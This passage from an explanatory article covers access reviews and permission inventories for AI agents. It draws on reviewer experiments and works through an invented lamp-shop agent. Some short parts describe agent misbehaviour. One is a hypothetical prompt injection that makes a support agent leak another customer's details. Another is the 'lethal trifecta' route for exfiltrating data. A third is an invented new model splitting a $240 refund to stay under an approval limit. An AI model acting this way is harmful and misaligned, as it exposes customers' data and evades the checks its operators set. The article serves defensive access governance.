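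Four of the flagged approvals were for two employees who had left the company. Their manager knew they had left and marked the permissions on her list for removal, but the system administrator responsible for these four did not know and approved them. An agent's technical owner could make the same mistake if the sponsor ended a project without telling him. Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

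### Experiments with reviewers

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed practitioners about access reviews and concluded that a reviewer needs to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in an experiment with 340 participants. AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one task and reduced it in another. Jaferian's doctoral thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives the number of participants as 430 in what appears to be the same experiment.

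A better interface saved time but barely improved accuracy. Baumer and colleagues tested a simpler change, selecting an answer in advance. They asked 102 participants at a German university, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, to review 160 permissions in a fictional marketing department. Half the permissions were excessive. Participants were given a short document describing the work of the department's three teams, and with some thought they could work out the right answer for every permission.

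There were three groups of 34 participants. One group saw "keep" preselected for every permission, another saw "remove", and the third saw no preselection. Anyone could change the selected answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages the researchers published for accuracy and number of removals.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Excessive permissions kept (of 80) | Needed permissions removed (of 80) |
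|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 20 | 8 |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 21 | 7 |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 16 | 13 |

Baumer and colleagues report an accuracy of about 92% for the group without a preselection, but their measure also counts 232 permissions that the employees never had and nobody reviewed. By the same measure, the department would have scored 87% with no review. The participants in this group got about 82% of their 160 decisions right.

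The preselected answer affected how many permissions people removed, but the three groups did not differ significantly in decision quality. With "remove" preselected, participants kept fewer excessive permissions and removed more of the needed ones. Baumer and colleagues write that this group removed fewer excessive permissions than the group without a preselection, citing the larger average share of excessive permissions among those its members kept (22.9% against 21.0%). But by the counts in the table, the group removed more of them, which is consistent with the researchers' separate comparison of right and wrong preselections.

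Two of the authors worked for Nexis, which makes the review software used in the experiment. Groll's 2021 study had four authors, three of whom were also affiliated with Nexis.

### Approval without scrutiny

Fear of breaking something cannot fully explain why reviewers approve so much access. Baumer's participants could not annoy colleagues or break systems, yet those without a preselection still kept 58% of the permissions when 50% would have been right. The researchers suggest that people tend to leave existing arrangements in place. If so, telling reviewers that nobody will blame them for a mistaken removal won't be enough to stop them from approving too much.

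Some participants hardly read the list. Two gave the same answer to all 160 permissions. Six finished in six minutes or less, spending at most just over two seconds per permission, and averaged 77%, below the 87% for no review at all. A company can identify such reviewers from the times of their decisions and ask someone else to check their work. Speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, since Baumer and colleagues found no significant link between time and accuracy across all participants.

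Shorter lists may help people concentrate, since participants who took longer also tended to report more frustration, but the experiment did not compare lists of different lengths. The researchers suggest, among other things, including only permissions that are new or have changed since the last review. This would leave out most stale permissions, since nobody has changed them. Splitting the list into several sessions, with one agent or application in each, keeps those permissions in the review.

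The length of the list may not be the main difficulty. Groll's company had an average of 84 decisions per reviewer, which would take about 14 minutes a quarter at the pace of Baumer's participants without a preselection. But those participants had a document that explained what each team needed, which real reviewers often lack. An inventory with a clear reason for each permission could help them more than a shorter list.

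**Usage data.** The date a permission was last used gives the reviewer a fact to start from, though it has the same limits as AWS's logs. Neither Jaferian's experiment nor Baumer's isolated the effect of showing these dates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

**Written reasons.** Some companies require reviewers to explain their approvals. One specialist whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed had tried this, but a reviewer got past the requirement by entering question marks in every field. It would be more practical to ask for reasons only for the few permissions that could allow serious damage, and to have someone read them.

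The experiment makes preselecting "remove" look better than it would be in most companies, because half of the permissions in the experiment were excessive. If only 23% were excessive, as the specialists estimated, and reviewers made mistakes at the same rates, preselecting "remove" on a list of 160 permissions would get rid of about two more excessive permissions and about eight more that people need. That may be worthwhile only for the most dangerous permissions.

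**Planted test items.** Organisers of crowd work, where many people label images or other data, can mix in items with known answers to test the workers. Groll and his colleagues mention this method but did not try it in an access review. A company could add a few invented permissions that are obviously wrong, such as payroll access for an agent that summarises the lunch menu. These should exist only on the review list, so that approving one grants nothing.

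Even an attentive reviewer will miss some planted items. Baumer's participants without a preselection kept about a quarter of the excessive permissions. If a reviewer misses each planted item with that probability, independently of the others, the chance of missing all three out of three is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Someone who approves all three is therefore probably not reading the list, but missing one is only weak evidence of that. Reviewers should know in advance that their lists may contain planted items, because a secret test could make them distrust the people running the review.

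### Recommendations from an AI system

In September 2025 Microsoft released a preview of the Access Review Agent, an AI agent that helps people review access in Entra. Bawa (2025) concedes in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance* that reviews are often a "checkbox exercise" in which reviewers approve long lists with little context. The agent checks how recently people signed in, how their access compares with their peers', and whether any of it looks unusual. It then presents a summary and recommendations in Teams, where the reviewer can ask questions before deciding. Administrators can view a map of the agent's activity.

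Bawa, who manages Microsoft's work on the product, promises faster and more confident decisions but gives no data on whether they are more accurate. Reviewers could become more confident simply because a system agrees with them.

Baumer's experiment offers some evidence on whether people defer to a suggestion. Most people corrected most wrong suggestions, but they also overruled some right ones. The researchers regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was right or wrong. In 160 decisions, participants would have made about 23 mistakes if every preselection had been right and about 34 if every one had been wrong. Without a preselection, they made about 28.

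Reviewers can make fewer mistakes by deferring to an accurate system than by using their own judgement. Suppose a system gives the right answer for 90% of the permissions. Reviewers who accepted all its recommendations would make 16 mistakes in 160 decisions, while reviewers who responded to suggestions as Baumer's participants did would make about 24 on average.

This calculation probably understates how much people would defer to Microsoft's agent. Baumer's participants saw the same answer selected for every permission and could easily notice that it did not depend on the individual case. A recommendation with a plausible explanation would be harder to overrule. An average also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. If the system always wrongly recommends keeping one kind of permission, reviewers who follow its recommendations will leave that permission in place everywhere.

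Comparing AI agents with their peers could cause this type of mistake in access reviews. Suppose 40 agents made from one blueprint all inherit an unnecessary permission to read mail. Each looks normal beside the other 39, so a system that searches for unusual access would probably not flag any of them. Bawa's examples all concern employees, and the announcement does not explain how the product would handle this case.

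Past decisions can also mislead a system, so a company that trains a recommendation system on years of careless approvals should expect it to recommend more of them. In Groll's first attempt, the models voted to keep almost everything because most reviewers had. The software could find mistakes only after the researchers gave more weight to models with relevant training.

Before relying on a system that recommends access decisions, a company can measure how much reviewers defer to it. It could hide the recommendations for a random tenth of the permissions and have an expert check a sample of decisions from both groups. It could also attach wrong recommendations to some of the planted items. If reviewers approve obviously excessive access more often when the system recommends approval, they are deferring too much. For the most dangerous permissions, reviewers could record a decision before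 seeing the recommendation, then explain any change of mind.

The Access Review Agent is also an AI agent with its own access. A reader commenting on Microsoft's announcement asked what permissions it needs in Entra ID. Any company that uses the agent should be able to answer this from its own permission inventory.

### Reviews of AI agents' permissions

None of these studies measured how well people review permissions that an AI agent already has. The closest, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), examined how people grant access. Its 205 participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share in situations involving, for example, health, finance or entertainment. They commonly gave the assistant too much access or too little.

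A person who grants access has a current task in mind and can see what the assistant wants the data for. A reviewer has to work out, perhaps a year later, whether the task still exists and whether removing the permission will break something. People also tend to leave things as they are, which usually means denying access when an agent requests it but keeping that access when it comes up for review.

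Wu and colleagues also built a system that predicts a person's permission decisions. Its predictions matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when the researchers used only its more confident predictions. A system that learns from someone who shares too much will therefore share too much on that person's behalf. A similar system for access reviews could accurately repeat a reviewer's habits without improving the decisions.

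Agents may also be harder to review than employees, partly because many organisations lack the records a reviewer would need. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey appears to come from Illumio, whose executive comments on the results. Illumio sells security products that restrict what systems can reach, so it benefits if companies worry about agents' access. The answers were also self-reported, and nobody checked whether the 49% could produce those records for an auditor.

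## A worked inventory and review schedule

A permission inventory should give reviewers the purpose of each permission, as the short document did for Baumer's participants. In this invented example, an online lamp shop has an agent that answers customers' e-mails. The agent went live on 15 June 2026 with five permissions, one of which the developers needed only for the pilot. The shop reviewed all five on 1 September and will review them again on 1 December.

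### The inventory

The first few lines describe the agent as a whole. Its purpose is to answer e-mails about orders and to refund lost or damaged goods. Its sponsor is the head of support. It runs on a model that the provider upgrades automatically, most recently on 10 November. The five permissions follow, with job titles where a real inventory would have names.

| Permission | Exact scope | Environment | What the agent can do with it | Can the shop undo it? |
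|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Read any order by its number | Production | See a customer's name, address and purchases | No, once the data has reached an outsider |
| Refunds | Create refunds of up to $100 each | Production | Send the shop's money to customers | Only if the customer pays it back |
| E-mail | Send from the support address to anyone | Production | Make promises in the shop's name, or send data to strangers | No |
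| Tickets | Read support tickets, add notes, change their status | Production | Close a complaint before any employee reads it | Yes, by reopening the ticket |
| Customer table | Read every row and column of the customer database | Production, but granted for the pilot | Copy the contact details of all 80,000 customers | No |

| Permission | Credential and expiry | Granted by, in 2026 | Owner | Last use | Last decision |
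|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Token issued at run time, lasts one hour | Head of engineering, 8 June | Head of support | 30 November | Keep, 1 September |
| Refunds | Payment key in a gateway, expires 6 January 2027 | Finance manager, 10 June | Finance manager | 30 November | Keep, 1 September |
| E-mail | OAuth grant on the support mailbox, no end date | IT administrator, 9 June | Head of support | 30 November | Keep, 1 September |
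| Tickets | API key in the agent's settings file, no expiry | IT administrator, 9 June | Head of support | 30 November | Keep, 1 September |
| Customer table | Database password in the same file, no expiry | A developer, 20 April | The same developer, now on another team | 3 November | Keep, 1 September |

| Permission | Justification | Remove it when |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Answers "where is my order?" e-mails, about 300 a week | The agent stops answering questions about orders |
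| Refunds | Refunds goods that the warehouse has marked lost or damaged, about 25 a week | The returns team takes over these refunds |
| E-mail | Replies to the customer who opened the ticket | Staff start sending the replies themselves |
| Tickets | Records each reply and closes answered tickets | The shop replaces its ticket system |
| Customer table | "Needed for support" | (blank) |

The exact scope should use the provider's own terms where they exist. Stripe, a payment company, publishes an *API permissions reference* that lists the permission that allows each operation in its interface. According to Stripe's *API keys*, a customer can tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent, which automatically subjects the key to approval rules. The tag also makes agents' keys easier to find. Someone has to test the credential to fill in the column on what the agent can do, as the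 PocketOS case showed.

Tool descriptions can help a little with the last column of the first table. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog (March 2026) explains four labels that a tool's maker can attach to it. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A tool without labels is treated as capable of destructive changes. The labels are hints, and a dishonest maker can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. Even an honest "read-only" label would be misleading for the customer table, because a tool that only reads the table could still leak 80,000 addresses, which the shop could never take back.

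### A justification that a reviewer can test

"Needed for support" fits almost any permission that a support agent could have, so nothing a reviewer finds can contradict it. In April the developer could have written this instead:

> The system uses this permission to find customers' orders during the pilot because the order service is not finished. The permission is due for removal when the order service goes live, which is planned for 8 June.

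With that entry, the reviewer on 1 September would have needed to check only whether the order service was running, which it had been for 12 weeks.

A testable justification names a task, gives a fact about it that the reviewer can check, and states what would make the permission unnecessary. The refund entry does this. If the warehouse marks 25 parcels a week as lost or damaged and the agent makes 70 refunds, the reviewer knows that the agent is refunding something else. The numbers will go out of date, but a reviewer who notices a wrong one can at least ask about it.

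A reviewer can also spot excessive scope by comparing a permission's scope with the specific reason recorded for it. The agent needs its e-mail permission to reply to the customer who opened the ticket, but the permission lets it write to anyone.

Borah (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, gives a hypothetical example of the harm that a leftover permission, like the one for the customer table, can cause. A support agent gets its token from an existing role during a two-week pilot, and nobody narrows the token's access afterwards. A customer then sends a message containing a hidden instruction to include another customer's details in the reply. The agent obeys, and the lookup succeeds because the token covers the whole customer table. Borah would require a company to justify each permission against a stated purpose before an agent goes into production, rather than let the agent inherit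 a role or copy the previous agent's access. He works for Akto, which sells security software for agents, but PocketOS and Microsoft's test application show that such leftover permissions exist.

### The review on 1 December

A security analyst who did not build the agent carries out the review, and the head of support answers her questions.

| Permission | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | About 290 lookups last week. In a test, the agent opened an order that belonged to someone other than the sender | Narrow to orders placed from the sender's address |
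| Refunds | Since 10 November, several customers have received more than one refund for the same order | Narrow to $100 per order and $1,000 a day in total |
| E-mail | All 3,900 messages since September went to the customer who had opened the ticket | Narrow to the address on the customer's order |
| Tickets | Used every day, and staff confirm the task | Keep, but replace the key with one that expires and move it out of the agent's files |
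| Customer table | Used on only one day since the launch | Remove |

The date of last use made the agent's access to the customer table look necessary. The log showed that the agent had read the table 14 times during a 20-minute failure of the order service on 3 November. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations. The analyst asked the head of support what the agent should do during such a failure, and he said it should tell customers that the answer would take a little longer, which doesn't require the table.

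The developers then ran 50 old tickets through a copy of the system without this permission, and the agent completed all of them. This doesn't prove that no ticket needs the table, because if 6% of tickets did, all 50 would still succeed about one time in 20. The shop therefore disables the database account for 30 days before deleting it, and the analyst confirms that the old password no longer works.

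The decisions on orders and e-mail depend on each other. The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", discussed in the post on MCP's labels, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An attacker who controls the content can trick an agent with all three into sending the data out. The shop's agent reads orders, receives e-mails from strangers and answers them. Limiting replies to the person who opened the ticket would not have been enough, because that person may be the attacker. With both changes, the agent can look up only the sender's own orders and can reply only to the address on them. If the attacker forges a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer.

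*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues more generally that reviewing permissions one at a time can miss such chains. The inventory therefore needs one more line that records the worst thing the agent could do by combining its permissions. The shop's line might read "could send one customer's order details to another; blocked on 1 December by matching addresses".

### How long a stale permission lasts

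The permission for the customer table became stale on 8 June and lasted until 1 December because the September review missed it. To calculate how long a stale permission lasts on average, let *T* be the number of months between reviews and *p* the probability that a review catches it.

1. The need for a permission ends at a random time between two reviews, so the next review is *T*/2 months away on average.
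2. It takes 1/*p* reviews on average to catch the permission. That is 1/*p* − 1 reviews after the first, and each adds *T* months.
3. The average life of a stale permission is therefore *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1), or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

Multiplying this by the number of permissions that become stale each month gives the average number of stale permissions at any time. The last column assumes that four become stale each month.

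| Interval | Probability of catching it | Average life | Average number outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.2 | 4.5 months | 18 |
| Quarterly | 0.9 | 1.8 months | 7 |
| Quarterly | 0.75 | 2.5 months | 10 |
| Yearly | 0.9 | 7.3 months | 29 |

As with the renewal of access packages, a careful quarterly review does better than a careless monthly one. If each quarterly review catches 90% of stale access (*p* = 0.9), monthly reviews remove it sooner only if each catches more than 43%. If switching to monthly reviews tires reviewers so much that they catch less than that, stale access will stay in place longer.

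The 0.75 value for *p* comes from Baumer's experiment, in which participants without a preselected answer removed three quarters of the excessive permissions. A company can estimate its own *p* by having two people review the same list separately. If the first finds 12 stale permissions and the second finds 8 of those 12, the second reviewer's *p* is about 0.67.

The formula assumes that needs end at random times, permissions become stale at a steady rate, and the company removes each stale permission as soon as a review catches it. It also assumes that every permission is on the list. An unrecorded token has a *p* of zero and lasts until it expires or someone finds it by accident.

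The most doubtful assumption is that successive reviews are independent, so that a permission missed in March is as likely as any other to be caught in June. The same reviewer will probably read the same vague reason and make the same decision. Suppose nine in ten stale permissions are obvious and always caught, while each review catches only 5% of the rest. A single review still finds about 90% of stale permissions, but with quarterly reviews a stale permission lasts 7.2 months on average, four times the formula's answer. Most of that average comes from the few permissions that reviewers keep missing. Changing the reviewer or the evidence between reviews may therefore help more than adding reviews.

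### Intervals based on risk

Several organisations recommend looking at what an agent could do before deciding how closely to supervise it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, uses similar factors and adds others, including access to sensitive data and exposure to outside systems.

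IMDA includes a case from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored every type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. About 60% of tickets fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer approves each fix in the middle tier, which covers 30% of tickets. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions.

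Dayos puts "access requests" in its lowest tier because it regards them as fully reversible. An administrator can revoke access the next day, but that doesn't undo what someone has already read. An access review should therefore judge reversibility by the worst result of using a permission, rather than by whether the grant can be revoked.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's model classified the calls, almost half of which came from software engineering. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer, which the lamp shop's agent does about 300 times a week. The percentage also covers only actions that agents took, and a reviewer has to consider what they could do.

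The intervals below are based on judgement, and no study has tested them. Where a security rule requires more frequent reviews, the rule takes precedence. The last column uses the formula with *p* = 0.75.

| Risk | What the permission allows | Interval | Average life of a stale permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moving money, deleting production data, granting access, contacting outsiders, or reading many people's data | Monthly | 0.8 months |
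| Medium | Changes that staff can undo, or reading one person's data at a time | Quarterly | 2.5 months |
| Low | Reading public or harmless internal information | Every six months | 5 months |

The lamp shop would review refunds and e-mail every month, and orders and tickets every quarter. The customer table would have been in the high group, with a review in July. The shop would review even the lowest group more than once a year, because AWS warns that problems can build up unseen for months under a yearly schedule.

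A simple cost model gives some support for reviewing different permissions at different intervals. Suppose a review takes place every *T* months, costs *c*, and catches each stale permission with probability *p*. If permissions become stale at a rate of *r* per month and each stale permission causes an expected loss of *h* per month, the total monthly cost is *c*/*T* + *rhT*(1/*p* − 1/2). This is lowest when *T* = √(*c*/(*rh*(1/*p* − 1/2))), so a permission whose expected monthly loss is nine times as high should be reviewed three times as often, other things being equal.

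Suppose a review of one agent costs $50 in staff time, and one of its permissions becomes stale every ten months. With *p* = 0.75, monthly reviews are cheapest if a stale permission has an expected cost of $600 a month, such as a 1% chance of losing $60,000. Quarterly reviews are cheapest if the expected cost is about $67 a month. Few companies could estimate these losses confidently, but they can use the calculation to find the expected loss that a chosen interval implies.

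### Events that should prompt an immediate review

The need for a permission often ends with an event that somebody at the company knows about. Suppose 60% of stale permissions come from such events and a review catches them within a week, while the rest wait for quarterly reviews with *p* = 0.9. The average life of a stale permission then falls from 1.8 months to about 0.9, roughly the same as if every permission were reviewed every six weeks.

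| Event | What to check | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Everything left from development | Before the first customer uses the agent |
| New tool or permission | The new access, and what it allows in combination with the old | Before the agent can use it |
| Changed model | Whether the existing limits still hold | Before the change, or the next working day if it was automatic |
| Owner leaves or changes jobs | Whether the new owner understands and accepts each reason | Before the old owner's last day |
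| Incident | Everything the agent could reach, including credentials it could find | Suspend dangerous access at once, and finish the review before restoring it |
| Retirement | Every credential and grant, at the provider that issued it | The day the agent stops |

IMDA's list of triggers is broader and includes a change in the business, a drop in performance and a new legal requirement. IMDA suggests a lighter process for minor changes, such as refined prompts, and a full review for material ones, such as a new model. But a few words in a prompt can also give an agent a new job. If the lamp shop adds the line "also help customers who want to change their address", the agent needs a different set of permissions. Microsoft recommends requiring re-approval whenever a workflow changes materially, which would cover this case.

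After an incident, what matters most is how quickly access can be removed. Borah recommends testing in advance how long it takes to revoke an agent's access, and aiming for seconds. He would report this time rather than the share of agents in the inventory, because a company can list every agent and still need weeks to stop one. But a company that can revoke a credential in ten seconds may still have hundreds of stale ones that nobody has thought to revoke.

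### The same permissions with a new model

Before 10 November, the lamp shop's agent passed any refund above $100 to an employee. When a $240 lamp arrived broken, the new model version tried to help the customer by making three refunds of $80. Each was within the agent's limit. Nobody had changed the agent's permissions, but the shop had relied on the old model not splitting refunds.

A more capable model can do more with unchanged permissions partly because it makes fewer mistakes in long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it finishes a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Some harmful sequences of permitted actions that were unlikely to succeed therefore become practical, including for an attacker who tricks the agent.

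A better model may also find routes that its predecessor missed, such as a password in a file. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find shortcuts that meet an objective but conflict with what the user wanted. It added that the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities or weak security controls increases the risk of unsafe actions.

The models that Yang and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they chose needlessly powerful tools. Changing the model could therefore make an agent more or less careful, and the company has to test the new model to find out.

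The company may not notice when an agent's model changes. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, a deployment can be set to upgrade to each new default version, upgrade only when its current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. Under the first policy, the upgrade happens within two weeks of a change in the default. An agent reviewed just before an upgrade could run on the new version for almost a whole review interval before its next scheduled review.

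Foundry also has a router that picks a model for each request. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that an update had added two models to the router's default set and removed four. Customers with default settings could get answers from models they had never evaluated, without deploying anything or changing a version number. Customers who had restricted the router to specific models did not get the new ones automatically.

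The inventory should therefore include the model, its version and its upgrade policy. Microsoft recommends recording these, along with the retirement stage and an owner, to plan upgrades. The same record can trigger access reviews. For an agent with high-risk permissions, it is safer to turn off automatic upgrades and test each new version before switching to it. The company then has to watch the retirement date, because a deployment with automatic upgrades turned off stops working when the provider retires its model.

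The team tests the new model in a copy of the system with no real money or customers, using tasks that the old model refused or passed to staff. The lamp shop could use 20 refund requests above $100. If the new model splits even one of them into smaller refunds, the shop needs a refund limit per order before it upgrades.

An agent can also start doing more without a new model. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of its coding agent's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also giving the agent harder tasks and trusting it more. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. No single event marks such a change, so scheduled reviews are still necessary.

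### Separate justifications or groups

Writing and checking a reason for every permission takes time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that people could spend significant time managing agents' permissions if companies keep using existing methods. It also cautions that having one AI agent act and another review the action is less secure than using two people, so companies can't simply hand the work to a second agent.

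A company with 40 agents like the lamp shop's has 200 permissions. If checking the evidence for each takes five minutes, reviewing them all monthly takes roughly 200 hours a year. If 40 of the permissions are high-risk, 80 medium-risk and 80 low-risk, the intervals proposed above reduce this to about 80 hours. Many companies can spare that time, but some agents have far more than five permissions. The GitHub token that Parkinson and colleagues describe gives an agent about 40 tools, which would take more than three hours to check one by one.

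Companies usually group permissions into roles. Noyan points out that they settled for roles because nobody could assign a person new permissions for every task, and argues that software can do this for agents. His system left too many tasks without a permission they needed, so most companies will need roles for some time. Microsoft's July 2026 article recommends building roles around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", and separating read permissions from write permissions.

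Grouping permissions can hide stale ones. If nine permissions in a group are still necessary and the tenth is stale, a reviewer will correctly conclude that the agent needs the group. For the tenth permission, *p* is then close to zero, however often reviews happen. Microsoft's access packages can have the same problem, because a sponsor renews the whole package.

A group is reasonable if its permissions serve the same task, have the same owner, would become unnecessary at the same time and could do similar damage. The reviewer should still see when the agent last used each permission, so she can split the group if the agent stops using part of it. Of the 40 GitHub tools, 16 can write. If the other 24 only read one repository that contains nothing sensitive, they could share an entry, which leaves 17 entries and cuts the checking time to under an hour and a half.

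The lamp shop's ticket permission sensibly groups reading tickets, adding notes and changing ticket status, since all three are part of answering a customer. Refunds need their own entry because a mistake costs money and a different manager is responsible. In September, the shop had in effect reviewed all five permissions as one group called "support", and had approved access to the customer table along with the rest.
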